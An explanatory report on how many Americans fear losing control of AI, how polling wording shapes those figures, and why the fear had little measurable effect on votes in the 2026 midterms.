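# Public fear of losing control of AI and its effect on elections

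## What is the fear of losing control of AI, and how could it affect an election?

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For a long time, the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and in the work of a small group of researchers. Many people now tell pollsters that it worries them, and politicians, especially in the United States, have had to guess whether this worry affects how people vote.

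In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, halfway through President Donald Trump's second term, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and many governors and other state officials. Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) puts them at 54 or more of the 100 Senate seats and, based on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

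### The fear and its neighbors

An AI system is out of control when it acts against its makers' intentions and they can't stop it. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice acts against its makers' intentions, but they can retrain it or switch it off. A drone that bombs a town on a general's orders may be a horror, but it is under control. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, scientists consider autonomous systems risky because people find it harder to step in and limit the damage.

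The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) grades loss of control on a scale. At level 5, the control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections no longer work and few options remain for containing the harm. The Institute expects loss of control to happen gradually, which would matter for elections because a slow process may never produce a single shocking event that dominates the news. Experts have not agreed on a single definition. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differ over which outcomes count and how soon they might come.

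Losing control of AI does not have to involve superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) or human extinction. The people who tell pollsters that AI threatens human survival therefore include both those who fear a runaway system and those who fear a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

Five other worries tend to turn up in the same surveys and the same speeches. A pollster who wanted to keep them apart could ask something like this:

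| Worry | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | How worried are you that AI systems will act against what people want and that nobody will be able to stop them? |
| Lost jobs | How worried are you that AI will replace you or someone in your household at work? |
| Misuse by people | How worried are you that criminals or hostile governments will use AI to attack others? |
| Power of technology companies | Do the companies that build AI have too much power, too little, or about the right amount? |
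| Data centers | Would you support or oppose a new data center (a building full of computers, often for AI) near your home? |
| Life changing too fast | Is everyday life changing too fast for you, too slowly, or at about the right speed? |

Loss of control differs from the other five worries because those could all come true even if AI systems did exactly what someone told them to do. The International AI Safety Report makes similar distinctions. According to Computer Weekly, it lists cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. According to heise, it classes the effects on jobs as a systemic risk.

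Voters' own worries are less clearly defined. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a *Newsweek* webinar held a week after the midterms with people who had spent the year listening to voters. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who had worked on campaigns in Texas and Michigan, recalled voters who felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." They meant control over their own lives, and Mamo said they were not angry about any one thing that AI had done. Young union members in Michigan talked to him about careers. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether the buildings would help companies spy on them. Counting all of these concerns as fear of losing control of AI would overstate how common that fear is.

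### From a fear to a vote

Suppose a voter does fear loss of control in the strict sense. Several more things have to be true before an election result changes. Political scientists have worked on this problem, which they call issue voting, since *The American Voter* (1960), in which Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes examined the presidential elections of 1952 and 1956. They asked how many people had an opinion on an issue, knew what the government was doing about it and saw a difference between the parties. RePass (1971), in *Issue Salience and Party Choice*, gives the result: across sixteen issues, between 18 and 36 percent of the public passed, depending on the issue. Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, later stretched the list to six conditions. Applied to AI, and with trust and turnout added, the steps are roughly these:

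1. The voter holds the view.
2. The voter gives it weight against everything else at stake.
3. The voter sees a difference between the candidates on it.
4. The voter trusts one side more to deal with it.
5. The voter turns out instead of staying home, or switches sides.

During the 1972 presidential campaign, Meier and Campbell interviewed 626 registered voters in and around Syracuse, New York, three times before election day about eleven issues. For each issue, they counted the people who cared about it, had a stable opinion, knew where both candidates stood and saw some difference between them. On the average issue, 21 percent met all four conditions. When Meier and Campbell required strong concern, certainty and a large difference, the figure dropped below 3 percent. The figures were this low even though they described the election, in which George McGovern ran against Richard Nixon during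 the Vietnam War, as perhaps the most issue-centered in recent history.

A poll answer is weaker evidence of a person's view than it seems. Converse interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and, as RePass recounts, calculated that about half had answered at random on one question, which asked whether to leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Another 30 percent had offered no opinion. RePass partly blamed the format, because people who only have to agree or disagree with a ready-made statement may be reacting to an idea they had never considered. Meier and Campbell found firmer opinions, with about 70 percent of people on the average issue staying on the same side, or staying unsure, during a campaign. Which finding better describes opinions about AI is an empirical question, but loss of control is abstract and unfamiliar, and many people will have first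 encountered it in films rather than in politics.

Salience, or weight, is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. RePass measured it by letting people name the most important problems themselves. In 1964 more than twenty-five issues came up with some frequency, and the largest, racial problems and civil rights, accounted for 21 percent of the problems that people named first. A category that combined the atomic bomb, disarmament and the United Nations accounted for 1.5 percent, two years after the Cuban missile crisis. Far more Americans than that were probably afraid of nuclear war, but they had other problems in mind when they thought about what the government should do.

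Salience can also rise. Vietnam drew 1.9 percent of those answers in 1964. By 1972, 37 percent of people in Syracuse met Meier and Campbell's looser test on Vietnam, more than on any other issue. The two figures measure different things, and one comes from a single city, but salience clearly rose. So a low reading for AI in one election is poor evidence about the election after next. For 2026, Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found AI at the bottom of the list of what had driven people's votes, at 1 percent. Although few had voted on the issue, the people surveyed still put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

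Even voters who care a great deal about an issue may not know the candidates' positions on it. Robison, in *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?*, followed the same Americans through 2008 and 2009 and found little evidence that caring about an issue led people to learn where the candidates stood. Candidates are often to blame, because voters can't tell them apart if they say nothing about an issue or say the same thing. Pomper (1972), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, showed that voters became better at telling the parties apart between 1956 and 1968. He thought the most likely reason was the 1964 campaign, which deliberately stressed ideological differences. If he was right, the findings in *The American Voter* partly reflected the quiet politics of the decade it studied.

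Hardly anyone favors losing control of AI, so a candidate who promises only to "keep humans in charge" gives frightened voters no basis for choosing. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, criticized picturing parties and voters as points on a line from left to right, and separated two kinds of issue. On a position issue, people want different policies. On a valence issue, they all want the same outcome, and the parties compete over who is more likely to deliver it. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, use the economy as an example. Everyone prefers a strong one, so its condition is a valence issue, but whether to get there by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue. Similarly, keeping AI under human control is a valence issue, but whether a federal agency should evaluate AI systems before release, as Nick Penniman of the reform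 group Issue One urged at the webinar, is a position issue on which candidates can disagree.

When everyone shares a goal, voters choose the party they trust most to achieve it. Political scientists call a party's reputation for handling an issue better than its rivals "issue ownership". Pollsters usually measure it with a direct question, such as one in Green and Jennings's collection about whether people trust Democrats or Republicans to do a better job with the economy. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, built a theory of campaigns on this idea. In his theory, candidates try to shift attention to the issues their party owns more than they argue over the same issues, and voters who are thinking about a problem lean toward the party with the better reputation for solving it. Petrocik compared news coverage, voters' own lists of important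 problems and their votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. He found that results followed the problems on voters' minds, even after allowing for the standard predictors of the vote.

If Petrocik is right, voters worried about an issue that no party owns have no reason to prefer either party, and neither party has much reason to raise it, so its salience stays low. How a party could come to own AI is less clear. Being known for talking about a subject may not be enough; Magyar and colleagues point to research in which the advantage comes from a reputation for competence on it. The book *Partisan Priorities* argues that ownership comes from neither the positions parties take nor their performance. Performance does matter to the vote in general, though. Schoen (2014), in *Voting Behaviour and Public Opinion*, reviews evidence that valence issues move votes more than position issues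 do, and that voters judge the past more than they weigh promises about the future. When the fear is about the future, voters have nobody to punish until something has gone wrong.

Polls about AI are least able to show the last step, in which the fear changes how someone votes. It doesn't change the vote of someone who trusts the Democrats on the issue but was going to vote Democratic anyway, and most people would vote for the same party regardless. *The American Voter* found that attachment to a party mattered far more than issues, and Schoen notes that an even older study, of the 1940 election, found many voters had made up their minds months ahead. The fear may have more effect in primary elections, since all the candidates share a party and primary voters tend to weigh issues more heavily.

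And votes that do move can cancel out. In a later study that RePass describes, Stokes worked out a factor's effect on an election result as

net effect = b × (average attitude − neutral point),

where b is how strongly the factor predicts individual votes. If worried voters split evenly between the parties, the term in brackets is zero, however large b may be. Take 1,000 voters and some invented numbers. Say that 600 fear loss of control, 60 of them give it real weight, 30 of those see a difference between the candidates, 20 trust one side more, and 15 of the 20 had already settled on that side. Five votes remain. If three go one way and two the other, all that fear has produced a net gain of one vote.

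A survey can also make opinions appear to shape votes when the influence runs the other way. People may pick a candidate first and then adopt the candidate's opinions, following what researchers call a party cue, a signal from a party or its leader that supporters use to form their own view. Meier and Campbell tested for this and found that September voting intentions predicted later opinions better than September opinions predicted later intentions. They were reluctant to conclude that issues did not matter, because most people had decided before the first interview, and of those still undecided in September, 55 percent went on to vote in line with their earlier opinions, while 30 percent voted the other way. Still, a match between fear of AI and a vote for a candidate who warns about AI is not, by itself, evidence that the fear came first.

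### Effects without a changed vote

Politicians can act on a fear before it affects any votes, because they expect voters to care later. At the webinar, Mamo said that governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both grown more skeptical of data centers as election day approached. Mamo took this as a sign of mounting public resistance, but admitted to not having seen their private polls. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results don't show whether the shift helped them. Their shift was also about data centers, but politicians would respond to the fear of losing control of AI in the same way, as long as they expected voters to care about it later. They wouldn't if they expected voters to forget, or donors to object more strongly than voters cared.

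Ballot measures, proposals that voters approve or reject directly, are an even shorter path from public fear to an election result. Voters don't have to compare candidates or trust a party, and the ballot raises the subject with people who would never have named it unprompted. That may be why the same election produced both Cygnal's 1 percent and, by Mills's count, 40 victories for the side opposing development in 41 local contests over data centers. But a measure settles only the question on the ballot. These contests were about buildings, so people could vote the same way whether they feared a runaway AI or a higher electricity bill.

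## How many people fear losing control of AI?

Between a quarter and four-fifths of Americans worry about something close to losing control of AI, depending on how pollsters ask. Few pollsters ask about loss of control in the strict sense. Most ask instead about human survival, oversight, superintelligence or the speed of development, and the results for each of those questions also include people with other worries.

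### Human survival

On September 30, 2026, five weeks before the midterms, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of American adults were concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent had little or no concern. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), so respondents were probably more anxious than usual.

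AI could threaten human survival without escaping human control, and another Quinnipiac question helps separate the two fears. Asked which danger concerned them more, 52 percent of people chose human beings using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Most of the rest had no opinion.

That 33 percent is probably the best single estimate of how many Americans put loss of control ahead of misuse, but it is rough because the choice doesn't show how much people fear either risk. Someone who picked human misuse may also be terrified of runaway agents, and those who picked agents may be only mildly worried about both.

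The survey company YouGov (2026) asked a starker question. Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, it asked 1,099 adult citizens from its online panel how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The total, 45 percent, is 28 points below Quinnipiac's figure.

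Some of the gap comes from people who gave no opinion. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18 percent chose it, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer. Without those people, YouGov's total rises to 54 percent and Quinnipiac's to 74, so 20 of the gap's 28 points remain. Much of that may come from the six months between the polls or from their wording, since an AI could threaten human survival without ending it.

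Worrying about an outcome is also different from expecting it. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of registered voters surveyed thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but few of those who thought so ranked AI among their top issues. The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026.

Far more people agree when the question is about risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. This is consistent with the 27 percent figure, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one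 in twenty could reasonably call that a moderate risk and still think extinction unlikely.

Most of these people are worried rather than terrified. When YouGov asked people that spring how they felt about advances in AI, and let them choose any number of words, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 23 percent "scared".

### Control, oversight and superintelligence

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Associated Press, in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, October 8, 2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed.

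This question is close to the right one, but it measures how important people consider control of AI rather than how much they fear losing it. Most people would also call it very important that bridges stay up, but few are nervous when they drive across one. The result also doesn't show that people put control first, since about as many in the same poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

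YouGov's spring survey comes nearer to measuring fear. It had a list of fifteen things that AI might bring about and showed each person ten of them at random. Here is how six of them compared:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
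| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 28% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |

More people were very concerned about the decline of human oversight than about jobs, or anything else on the full list except deepfakes. Three times as many were very concerned about it as about the end of the human race. But human oversight also declines when an insurance company lets software reject claims, even if the company can switch that software off whenever it wants. Someone who dislikes that idea may never have thought about an AI that resists correction.

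People also firmly support human oversight of life-and-death decisions. When YouGov asked whom they trusted more to make decisions about deadly force, 53 percent chose military leaders and 3 percent chose the military's AI systems. Most of the rest were unsure.

The word "control" can be misleading in polls about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That is a complaint about choice and privacy as much as about safety. It is closer to what voters told Andrew Mamo, that the world was spinning out of their control, than to a fear that AI will escape human control.

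Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) comes closer to the subject because it covers AI that makes decisions without human supervision. It surveyed 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, and its title states the main finding. The respondents came from an online marketplace for survey takers, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, so they aren't a random sample of the public.

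Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a poll on superintelligence conducted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. The poll surveyed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. About 64 percent thought that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it is proved safe and controllable. Only about 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The Institute has a stake in the results, and a condition like "safe and controllable" is hard to oppose, but 5 percent is still very little support for fast, unregulated development.

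In YouGov's spring survey, 10 percent of Americans said AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely to become so. A majority therefore find the premise of the fear plausible, whether or not they expect people to lose control.

Under a strict definition, probably about a quarter to a third of Americans fear losing control of AI. Quinnipiac's 33 percent and *The Argument*'s 27 percent fall roughly in that range, and the shares who are very concerned about survival or extinction, 38 and 18 percent, lie on either side of it. The much larger figures mostly reflect people who want humans in charge and would be uneasy if they weren't.

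### Unease about AI in general

Poll results vary less on the speed of AI development. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said too fast in a survey of February 17–23, 19 percent said about right and 2 percent said too slow. In a May survey by YouGov (2026), 71 percent said too fast.

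Different pollsters asked these questions over eight months, and about two-thirds of the public agreed each time. It is less clear which fears led them to agree. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that the greatest concern was losing jobs, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Theusch also said that people relate to *The Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity. A pollster who asked Theusch about the speed of AI development would have recorded one answer for both worries.

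Few of the people who think AI is moving too fast want to end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 47 percent chose slowing down from four options, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

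The broadest surveys ask whether AI is good or bad. Our World in Data (November 2026) compared five of them in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive answers in each. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac made people choose between more harm and more good in their daily lives, 53 percent chose harm and 34 percent chose good. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, people could call AI's present effect on society mixed, and most did, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent called it positive.

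None of this is evidence about whether people fear losing control of AI. A parent whose child cheats on homework with a chatbot has good reason to view AI negatively but may never have thought about rogue agents.

### The trend since 2023

Pollsters have mostly changed their questions as AI changed. Our World in Data (2026) names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that allow comparison over time, and they cover automation at work and whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Quinnipiac has a series that starts in May 2023, but it asks workers how concerned they are that AI may make their jobs obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The share who were at least somewhat concerned was 24 percent in 2023, 21 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026.

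No comparable series seems to exist for loss of control in the strict sense. The closest is YouGov's question about the end of the human race, which it has repeated in the same words. The first two results come from YouGov (2023) and a YouGov (2023) follow-up that November, the late 2024 result comes from MarketingProfs, and both 2025 results come from YouGov (2025).

| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
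|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

How much fear appears to have risen depends on the starting date. It rose nine points between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026, which is more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. But the first survey, in April 2023, and the last differed by only one point, which could easily be chance.

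The first figure may have been too high, because the poll asked the question straight after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which drew complaints from critics. YouGov explains that it ran a second poll of 1,000 people a few days later, from April 7 to 11. This time it first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say that AI couldn't do it. The total was again 46 percent, so the early peak looks real.

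It also came just after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, while the letter was in the news. The fear may have faded as the coverage did, and then returned.

General attitudes toward AI followed a similar path in one other series of surveys. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. If fear of extinction rises and falls with people's overall opinion of AI, some people who report it may be expressing dislike of the technology more than a belief that it could cause extinction.

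Pew's series has no such dip. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Pew also offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, so people whose views of AI shift slightly can stay in that group without changing the share who are more concerned.

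YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42 and 45 percent in 2023. The national total had probably passed its 2023 level by the midterms, unless moderates had become much less concerned.

### Who is worried

YouGov's spring 2026 survey is the most detailed source on who fears the end of the human race. The totals below combine the "very" and "somewhat" answers.

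| Group | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 45% |
| Women | 20% | 46% |
| Ages 18–29 | 15% | 43% |
| Ages 30–44 | 18% | 43% |
| Ages 45–64 | 19% | 48% |
| Ages 65 and over | 17% | 44% |
| No college degree | 20% | 46% |
| College degree | 14% | 43% |
| Democrats | 21% | 52% |
| Independents | 15% | 38% |
| Republicans | 18% | 48% |

The smallest of these groups had only about 200 people, so gaps of a few points mean little. Most of the groups had similar results.

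Men and women hardly differ in their fear of extinction from AI, even though women are more pessimistic about AI in general. Half of the women in the survey expected its effects on society to be negative, compared with 40 percent of the men. Fear of extinction doesn't seem to explain that difference.

Education was linked more to how sure people were than to how worried they were. Among people without a college degree, 22 percent answered "not sure", compared with 10 percent of graduates. Graduates were more likely to be not very or not at all concerned (48 percent, against 32 percent of people without degrees). Strong concern was more common among Black (25 percent) and Hispanic (27 percent) respondents than among white respondents (14 percent), though the survey included only around 150 Black and 150 Hispanic people.

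Fear of AI used to differ greatly by age. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and over. Three years later, the share had fallen by 17 points among the young and risen by 14 among the old, leaving the two groups level. The exact figures are uncertain because the 2023 poll led up to the question differently and its age groups were small, but the much larger poll before it had also found older people less concerned about extinction.

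Yet young Americans have become warier of AI on other measures. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that concern about AI in daily life was still rising among adults under 30, while most of the rise among older people had come by 2023. Gallup's downturn in 2026 was also sharpest among the young. Pew connects the change to jobs, which may reconcile the findings, since finding a first job is a more immediate concern for an unemployed graduate than AI ending the world. Polls disagree about which age group is more worried about the speed of AI. Fortune reports more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, whereas YouGov found in the spring that adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to call the pace about right.

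Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried about AI in the spring of 2026. They differed by four points on the question about extinction, and a YouGov poll for *The Economist* around the end of May found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Independents were the least worried on both questions, partly because more than a fifth of them had no view about extinction.

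By the fall the gap between the parties was much wider. About three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The pollsters asked different questions, so figures from different polls can't be compared directly, but Democrats were more worried than Republicans in each.

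There had been earlier signs of a gap between Democrats and Republicans. Between February 18 and March 1, YouGov asked 2,177 people about the danger that any technology would end the human race, and 46 percent of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans.

One possible cause is President Trump, who spoke out against slowing AI development because China might pull ahead. Such a party cue should have made conservatives less afraid, but the share who were afraid on YouGov's question about the end of humanity barely changed, from 45 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026. Nearly all the change was among liberals. They may have been reacting against Trump, against the technology executives they associate with him, or simply to the news, but the polls don't show which.

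The fear is now more common on the left, which matters for elections because many of the people who hold it were going to vote Democratic anyway. But more than two in five conservatives hold it too.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people less afraid that it will end humanity. In April 2023, 63 percent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, the figure was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36 percent among the general public.

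There are two reasons to be careful about concluding that people who understand AI best fear it most. First, frequent users tend to be younger, and in 2023 younger people were far more worried. The age difference in use was still large in June and July 2026, when a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34 percent of people 65 and over never used AI, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. Second, people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that using AI seems to raise people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge."

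Frequent users also like AI more. In June 2025, 51 percent of people who used it at least weekly told YouGov that it would have a positive effect on society, and 27 percent expected a negative one. The balance among all Americans was roughly the reverse. People who find AI useful every day can still worry about what future systems will do.

### Other countries

Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos ranks Americans among the most pessimistic.

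But a Brazilian and a German who both say AI makes them nervous may have different things in mind. It is hard to find a survey that asks about losing control of AI in the same words across many countries. National polls sometimes ask about related subjects. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question is about what could happen, while YouGov's American series asks how much people worry, so the two can't show whether the British are more afraid than the Americans.

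## How firm is the fear, and what changes it?

The fear looks strong when pollsters describe a danger and ask people how much it worries them, but much weaker when people have to bring up the danger themselves or choose it over others. Headlines and talks can raise it slightly, at least for an evening. It is harder to tell whether the warnings and incidents of 2026 raised it, because few pollsters asked the same question before and after them.

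### Prompted and unprompted answers

In June 2026, Fox News pollsters asked 1,002 registered voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 10 percent said they were afraid of AI or called it dangerous, 12 percent were cautious, and 14 percent called it a bad idea. Another 14 percent called it innovative or helpful, and 5 percent mentioned threats to jobs. Fox classed the answers of 1 percent as fears of science fiction, a category that would probably have included any mention of runaway machines.

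About ten weeks earlier, 45 percent of Americans had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be right because, as RePass pointed out, people may react to a ready-made statement about something they had never considered. The unprompted answer is probably a better guide to what voters have in mind when nobody has raised the subject, while the prompted answer is probably a better guide to how they might react if a candidate raised it.

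The two kinds of answer have also changed differently over time. The share of voters who told Fox unprompted that AI was frightening or dangerous fell from 16 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2026, while YouGov's figure was almost the same in the spring of both years. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a July column from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried fell over three years to around four in ten. More people now use chatbots at work, so a chatbot may be what they think of first when asked about AI.

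Naming AI may add to the fear. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned, compared with the 45 percent for AI alone. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because "a technology" covers AI as well as other dangers such as nuclear weapons. Chance could explain most of this small gap, but it is also what one would expect if people find a named danger easier to imagine than a general one.

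### Rating a danger and ranking it

People can rate any number of dangers as likely but can rank only one first. The table below shows the results for AI and nuclear war when pollsters asked about the causes of human extinction in three different ways. For the first nuclear war entry, pollsters used the term "nuclear weapons".

| What people had to do | Chose AI | Chose nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
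| Rate each cause separately (YouGov, April 2023) | 44% | 70% |
| Pick up to three causes from a list (YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)) | 16% | 55% |
| Pick the single likeliest cause from a list (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 4% | 42% |

The share of people who selected nuclear war fell by two-fifths between the easiest task and the hardest, while the share who selected AI fell by nine-tenths. Many people evidently think AI could end humanity but something else would probably do it first. The 4 percent who selected AI in that survey chose it from a list, so the figure doesn't show how many people name AI unprompted, though it is sometimes read that way. Without the list, even fewer might have thought of it.

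Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults partly because it was unsure what YouGov's question measured. Someone who is "concerned" about extinction might think it is probable, think it would be terrible if it happened, or worry about it often. So Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. In the same survey, 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty.

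People may hide a fear that makes them look foolish but still attribute it to others. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked survey respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans considered extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent, a little above the 9 percent who held the view themselves. Embarrassment could explain the difference, but so could inaccurate guesses.

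Loss of control also ranks lower in more recent surveys that make people choose between concerns. In Quinnipiac's September poll, a third of people were more concerned about autonomous agents than about humans misusing AI. FAI reports that voters who had to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control leaned toward economic disruption.

### Wording and sponsors

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several groups have since asked people whether they agree with it, so their results can be compared to see how much agreement depends on who asks and who is asked.

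The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that July, and 70 percent agreed. Rethink Priorities put the figure at 59 percent the same year, with 26 percent opposed. The institute's higher number might reflect its advocacy, but it also polled voters rather than all adults, and the two surveys may have differed in their other questions or answer options. Rethink Priorities isn't entirely neutral either, since it has ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people take extinction from AI seriously. The choice of respondents mattered more than the sponsor. When students at Harvard surveyed 273 undergraduates in 2024, about 40 percent agreed.

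People who disagreed with the statement told Rethink Priorities why. About 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them saw other risks in it. Only about 9 percent said that AI would stay under human control, so confidence in human control doesn't seem to be the main reason for disagreeing.

Small changes in wording matter too. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favor of a pause on some AI research and 25 percent against, while YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in favor. Rethink Priorities attributed its lower figure to more neutral wording. Its question referred to support from "some" technology leaders, instead of more than 1,000, and mentioned that others disagreed. That explains only part of the gap, because YouGov had tried a version with an opposing argument and still found 60 percent in favor. In both organizations' surveys, supporters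 outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more.

The difference was bigger when pollsters asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Monmouth University, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", found that only 9 percent expected more good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48 percent. The two polls also offered different answer options, but Monmouth's description may have lowered its figure by making people think of robots in films.

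Pollsters can also get people to agree with almost opposite statements, so advocates on either side could cite a real number that suits them. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 61 percent of adults agreed in July that they felt anxious about the rise of AI and 48 percent that they were excited about what it could bring to their lives, so at least 9 percent agreed with both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that when a recent Pew survey offered a middle answer, 37 percent chose it and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

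Editors also choose how strongly a headline describes a poll's result. Three outlets apparently covered the same Politico poll in September. The Express Tribune wrote that a majority "see risk", Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) called it fear, and Landymore described the majority as terrified.

### What people mean by control

In the Fox poll, 79 percent of voters said they controlled technology and 20 percent said technology controlled them, which seems to contradict other findings in this field. Fox found the same split nearly 30 years ago, before smartphones and social media.

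Four-fifths of voters can feel in control while many still worry about AI, because most of them were probably thinking about their own phones and laptops when they answered. A person can switch off a phone and still doubt that anyone could switch off a future AI system. The question also didn't cover the future, which is what people fear. Answers have hardly changed between the dial-up era and the arrival of chatbots, so they are unlikely to depend much on people's views of any particular technology.

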